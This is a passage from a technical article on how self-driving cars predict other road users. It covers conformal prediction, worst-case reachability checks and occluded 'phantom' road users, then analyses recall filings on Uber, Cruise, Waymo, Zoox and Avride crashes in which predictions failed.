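"90% coverage" is an average over all kinds of scene. Suppose 95% of cases are cars driving straight on and 5% are cars turning, and the circles contain 94% of the straight cases but only 14% of the turns. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90, but the circles miss six out of seven turning cars. Engineers can calibrate turns separately, but they need enough recorded turns to do so, and they need a maneuver prediction so that the planner can use the right calibration before a car turns.

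The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the true coverage for any one set typically lies between about 87% and 93%.

Ninety per cent is also far too low for a decision that could cause a crash. The junction calculation required a risk below 1 in 10,000. Conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration cases for that level, and with that many the margin equals the largest error in the set, so a single tracking fault could make the circle wider than the road.

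The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. If engineers calibrate the margin in dry weather and a quarter of errors exceed that 3.2 m margin in the rain, coverage falls to 75%, and the output does not show the drop. The same can happen in a new city, since predictors are often less accurate away from the roads they were trained on.

An adaptive version adjusts the margin during driving. If it widens the circle by nine units after each miss and narrows it by one unit after each hit, the changes balance when one prediction in ten misses. This restores the average miss rate over a long drive, but the circle starts to widen only after the first misses.

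The ego vehicle's own actions cause a less obvious failure. Suppose the calibration data come from a cautious planner that merges only into large gaps, where other drivers hardly react. The prediction errors are small, so the circles are small, and a planner that uses them will treat tighter gaps as safe. In those gaps other drivers brake or close up, which they rarely did in the calibration data. Engineers can recalibrate with the new planner, but the new circles change its driving again. As a precaution, they can change the planner in small steps and widen the margin each time to allow for other drivers' possible reactions.

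The 90% guarantee can fail even if no other road user reacts to the vehicle, because it applies to a gap drawn at random. A planner that compares twenty gaps and picks the one that appears to have the most room will tend to pick one whose room the prediction overestimates.

### Caution, chosen numbers and hidden road users

Critics of worst-case limits expect them to make a car drive too cautiously. Pek and Althoff tested this on the route between Unterschleißheim and Munich by checking, at each moment of a human's driving, whether a fail-safe trajectory existed. Of the four drives, they report the one with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) would have triggered the fallback. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

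| Cause | Checks | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car in front | 26 | Justified |
| The sensor data were too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| The software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| The solver failed to find a trajectory | 14 | Unjustified |
| A car ahead left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

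The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Better maps and software should remove many unjustified cases, but a passenger might also find the 18 interventions triggered by uncertain data overcautious, since the road may have been clear. Pek (2020) also reports in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* that people in a user study of adaptive cruise control felt safer and more comfortable with the safety layer.

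The human driver had the right of way on most of this route, so the test provides little evidence about merging into dense traffic. A rule that requires staying 40 m behind the car ahead excludes every gap in a queue of cars 22 m apart, and the freezing problem returns.

The numerical limits are harder to defend. Koschi assumes by default that other cars brake at up to 8 m/s², but Pek and Althoff used 5 m/s² in their driving experiments. A car braking at the limit from 14 m/s stops in 12.25 m at 8 m/s² and 19.6 m at 5 m/s². If the ego vehicle assumes the lower limit, it could plan to use about 7 m of road where a car that braked harder might be standing. The range is even wider for pedestrians. IEEE's review of published speeds includes an average of 1.5 m/s at one crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing elsewhere, and 12.4 m/s for a runner.

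Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that manufacturers and regulators should settle the values together. IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose them for a given situation, update them as it develops and check the resulting model, but warns that following its guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The better reply is that a learned predictor also makes assumptions, through its training data, and nobody can list them, whereas a regulator that thinks a stated value of 5 m/s² is too low can demand 8 m/s².

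Road users whom the sensors can't see have no track from which to compute a reachable set, so Koschi's software adds hypothetical ones, called phantoms. It places a phantom wherever a lane, cycle path or pavement crosses the edge of the visible area, if one there could affect the ego vehicle, and considers every speed that its limits allow for moving phantoms. At a simulated city junction, it added three moving vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. The Munich road tests were easier in this respect because the software assumed a clear view of a fixed rectangle around the car and placed phantoms only at the rectangle's edges.

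Planning for phantoms can force the ego vehicle to drive slowly. Suppose a pedestrian behind a parked van could step out at 2 m/s, and the ego vehicle passes with 1 m to spare. The pedestrian would be in its path after 0.5 s. If the ego vehicle needs 0.3 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it can drive at no more than 1.6 m/s, or walking pace, to stop by then. With 2 m to spare, it could drive at 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h. In a street lined with parked cars, the planner must either accept such speeds or assume that nobody will step out.

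Despite these objections, a neural network can still propose the trajectory, while a separate checker holds a fallback that does not depend on the network's forecast. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) uses this approach in a design with several driving behaviours, each of which must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. The checker compares the fail-safe trajectory with the worst-case positions of other road users. The planner can then use the most likely future to drive smoothly. If the forecast is wrong, the vehicle brakes instead of colliding, provided the sensors have detected every road user and the limits hold.

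Braking can still lead to an accident. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² from 14 m/s, and the driver 14 m behind brakes equally hard but reacts after 1.5 s. That driver needs a gap of 21 m to stop in time, and so hits the ego vehicle. Under legal safety the follower is at fault, so the checker would have approved the maneuver. To avoid this collision as well, a planner has to predict how closely the driver behind is following and whether that driver is paying attention, and brake earlier and more gently when it can.

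## Crashes in which a prediction was wrong

Official filings in the United States describe five cases, one of them fatal, in which an automated car wrongly predicted how another road user would move. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the fatal crash. The main sources for the other four are recall reports that the companies sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Each recall was a software update that the company had already installed.

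### Uber, 2018: a pedestrian without a goal

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at 45 mph (20 m/s) in Tempe, Arizona. A woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 39 mph, and she died.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software made its predictions:

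1. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. It gave the object a goal that depended on the class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of following that lane.
3. It generated several possible trajectories from the goal and the object's earlier positions.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's earlier positions, so it briefly had no movement to extrapolate. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could extrapolate their motion while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one. The investigators' timeline, slightly shortened here, shows the result.

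| Time before impact | Speed of the SUV | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
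| 2.5 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

None of these predictions had her crossing the road. Even when her classification stayed the same long enough for the software to use her earlier positions, it assumed her goal was to follow the lane and predicted that she would move along the road.

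About 1.5 s before impact, the planner chose a path to the right of the pedestrian, whom the system had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 s she was in that path too, and the system detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking. By then it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and in such cases it was designed only to sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

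NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. The wrong predictions were only part of what went wrong, but a correct one could have prevented the crash. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by 5 m/s² each second, so it needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph. Based on the speeds in the timeline, the SUV was about 48 m from the point of impact 2.5 s before the crash and 22 m from it 1.2 s before. This rough calculation, which is not an NTSB finding, suggests that the SUV could still have stopped if the software had predicted at 2.5 s that the pedestrian would keep walking.

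A pedestrian's goal corresponds to a vehicle's maneuver, so the missing goal was a gap in the list of maneuvers. Discarding the earlier positions was a separate error in trajectory prediction. Even a constant-velocity prediction would probably have put the pedestrian in the SUV's path, if the software had kept her earlier positions when her classification changed and had not overridden the prediction with a goal.

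Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. It also ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, this version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact. That version included other changes, so the test doesn't show how much the new prediction method contributed.

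### Cruise, 2022: the right turn that never came

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car began an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car then left the turning lane, continued straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear.

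The system predicted the wrong maneuver, and the planner made the error worse by stopping the car where a vehicle going straight would pass. The impact was near the back of the car, so moving a few more metres might have cleared the other driver's path, though the filing does not give the positions needed to check this.

The other car's speed was evidence against a right turn. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a turn with a radius of 10 m requires a sideways acceleration of 32 m/s², about three times what ordinary tyres allow. The driver could turn only after braking hard, so every moment without braking made a turn less likely. A predictor that gave illegal maneuvers a small starting probability could have used this evidence. An estimate of the driver's general behaviour might also have helped, since a driver well over the speed limit may be more likely to ignore a lane marking. It is unclear whether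 either would have changed the prediction in time.

Cruise reports only one such event in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. That gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 1 in 5 million to 1 in 22,000 turns. Most of those turns presumably did not involve a speeding car in a turning lane, so the rate is weak evidence of how well the software handled such cars.

The police found the other driver most at fault. Cruise stopped making unprotected left turns after the crash and gradually resumed them after a software update on 6 July. Cruise concluded that the updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

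### Cruise and Waymo, 2023: a bending bus and a backwards pickup

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software predicted the bus's motion as if the hidden front section were still moving forward and pulling the rear section with it. The bus was actually slowing down, so the car braked too late.

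The error was in trajectory prediction, and a correct maneuver label would not have prevented it, because the bus was driving ahead in the lane, only more slowly than predicted. If the bus braked at 2 m/s² (an invented figure), it would be 9 m short of a constant-speed prediction after 3 s. Extrapolating the motion of the visible rear section, including its deceleration, would have been simpler and more accurate. The faulty software had been in use since 12 January and was on 300 vehicles. Cruise replaced it two days after the crash.

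The case Waymo reported also involved two connected parts, a tow truck and the pickup it was pulling backwards in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. The pickup's wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle instead of directly behind the truck. The truck was in a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup, and a second Waymo car hit it a few minutes later. Both impacts were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

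Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the crashes to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion but does not give the prediction. A plausible explanation is that the software expected the pickup to move in the direction it was pointing, as the bicycle model does. If a vehicle moves along the road at 10 m/s while pointing 20° away from its direction of travel, that model predicts that it will drift sideways at about 3.4 m/s. The pickup would seem about to leave the lane, although it was not moving sideways. A constant-velocity prediction based on the measured motion would have been nearly right.

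The software could also have compared its earlier predictions with what happened. If it predicted that the pickup would clear the lane within a second, and the pickup was still there a second later, that was a good reason for the planner to stop using the prediction. The second crash also shows a risk particular to fleets, which is that many vehicles can share one fault. Two human drivers might have misjudged the pickup differently, but all 444 recalled vehicles had the same fault. All of them had been fixed by 12 January 2024.

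### Zoox, 2025: too sure that a car would pull out

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was driving in the right-hand lane in Las Vegas when a car approached from the side to cross in front of it. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right. The car stopped instead and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the front of the car.

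Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes a crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a vehicle that edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The planner chose a path that was safe only if the other car kept moving.

The predicted maneuver was wrong, but the filing puts more emphasis on the predictor's confidence. Suppose that 60% of cars that edge out like this go on to cross, and the predictor gave crossing a probability of 0.95 (invented figures). Correcting the probability to 0.6 would help a planner that weighs both futures or keeps a contingency plan, but not one that prepares only for the most likely future, because crossing would still be more likely. Braking in the lane could have worked whether or not the car crossed, if the robotaxi had started braking early enough.

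Zoox found that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. Zoox did not explain why in the filing, but stopping distance may be part of the reason. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 32 m to stop from 40 mph and 18 m from 30 mph. At the higher speed, the planner has to choose a maneuver while the other car is farther away and its driver's intention is less clear. Zoox updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

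### Would a worst-case check have helped?

None of the filings tests a check based on reachable sets or minimum distances, so the last column of this table is analysis.

| Case | Error | What the ego vehicle did | Would a worst-case check have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Missing goal and discarded track | Kept going until too late | Yes, if it covered unidentified objects |
| Cruise, 2022 | Wrong maneuver | Stopped in the other car's path | Probably, if applied before the turn |
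| Cruise, 2023 | Wrong motion model | Braked too late | Yes, if based on the visible rear section |
| Waymo, 2023 | Wrong motion model | Drove into the pickup, twice | Yes, if based on measured motion |
| Zoox, 2025 | Unwarranted confidence in a maneuver | Steered towards where the other car stopped | Yes, by ruling out the swerve |

In Tempe, a set of possible paths that allowed any unidentified object to move at walking pace in any direction would have contained the woman's actual path, while a set built from the rules for bicycles in a traffic lane might not have. However, a car that uses the broader set slows down for every unidentified object near its lane, and Uber had added the braking delay to avoid reacting to false alarms.

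It is less clear whether such checks would have prevented the left-turn crash. A check that excludes illegal maneuvers, as Koschi's does, could have wrongly ruled out, as the predictor did, that the oncoming car would go straight on from the turning lane. But Pek and colleagues also require an escape route that does not end in the middle of a junction. Even a legal right turn by the oncoming car would have conflicted with the Cruise car's path, so this requirement could have kept the Cruise car from starting its turn if its sensors had already detected the other car.

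A safe-distance rule would have required the Cruise car to leave enough room to stop if the bus braked hard, whatever the predictor expected. The rule would still have failed if it had used the assumed position of the bus's hidden front section. A rule-based check could also have failed with the pickup, which was moving tail first. Koschi's rules exclude reversing, so a check that relied on the direction the pickup was facing could have ruled out its real motion.

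In the Zoox crash, the reachable set would have included the other car stopping where it was, so the check would have rejected a path through that space. The set would also have included the car pulling out, which would have left early braking as the main option. On a road with many driveways, a robotaxi using this check would brake for many drivers who were going to wait anyway.

### Braking for a collision that was not coming

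Unnecessary braking has caused crashes too. In April 2024, two Zoox test vehicles braked harder than necessary and motorcycles hit them from behind. Zoox's chronology places the first crash in Las Vegas, where the software braked for a cyclist alongside the vehicle while a motorcyclist was accelerating to overtake. It places the second in San Francisco four days later, where a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly from behind and the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision".

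Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that both motorcyclists were injured. The San Francisco crash resulted from a wrong prediction about a road user behind the vehicle, and braking made a collision with them more likely. Zoox told NHTSA that it did not consider either issue a defect but agreed to a recall in March 2025.

### Later recalls and other kinds of fault

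The most similar later case involves Avride, whose cars carry a human operator and give rides through Uber in Dallas. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 crashes, one of which led to a claim of minor injury. In videos of the crashes, Avride cars changed lanes into vehicles beside them and failed to slow for vehicles entering their lane. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says this behaviour may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness".

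Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) states that the system could carry out inaccurate sideways maneuvers "with high confidence". Zoox used similar wording, but Avride's phrase describes the ego vehicle's own maneuver. The software may have predicted the neighbouring cars' movements wrongly, or predicted them correctly and planned badly. As a remedy, Avride restricted the planner, for example by blocking lane changes when the system identifies a possible conflict.

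Other recent recalls concern different parts of the system. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the risk to the vehicle losing detection of a person lying next to it. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because the software failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

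Waymo issued two more recalls in November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. In both cases the car failed to recognise or obey a restriction on its own route, so better predictions of other drivers would not fix the problem.

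In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. It is hard to tell whether this was a prediction error. If the SUV hid the child from the sensors, avoiding the crash depended more on driving slowly as a precaution than on prediction.

### What the filings leave out

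Apart from the Tempe investigation, these accounts come mainly from the companies involved. Cruise said its car in the 2022 crash had chosen the less dangerous of two risks. Cruise adds in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that NHTSA had suggested a recall notice and that the company agreed "in deference to the agency's position". Without that suggestion, there might have been no public recall report on the crash.

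Zoox's accounts of the Las Vegas crash also differ. The recall report describes a vehicle creeping out of a driveway, but the company's public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, says the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. The difference matters for judging the prediction because it is more reasonable to expect a fast-moving car to continue than a creeping one. The recall report also says there were no injuries, but the crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), updated in June, says the other driver had claimed neck, back and wrist pain. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that data in such reports may be incomplete or unverified.

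Five cases are too few to show which level of prediction fails most often. They also exclude wrong predictions that did not lead to a crash, for example because the planner left enough room or the other driver braked. Avride used records of near misses in its internal review, but its recall report does not include the number of near misses. Without such counts, nobody outside a company can calculate how often its predictions are wrong or how often its planner compensates for the error.

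Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures count crashes regardless of fault and cover only surface streets, not freeways. They measure the whole driving system, not just its predictions.

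The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 or so for human drivers over the same distance. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. Predicting other drivers' maneuvers is very important at intersections, so the low number of crashes there suggests that uncorrected prediction errors are not frequent. But Waymo's cars would have fewer crashes than human drivers even with mediocre predictions, because they never drive drunk or look at a phone.

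The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also found a large reduction, with Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise, Zoox or any other company because only Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver.
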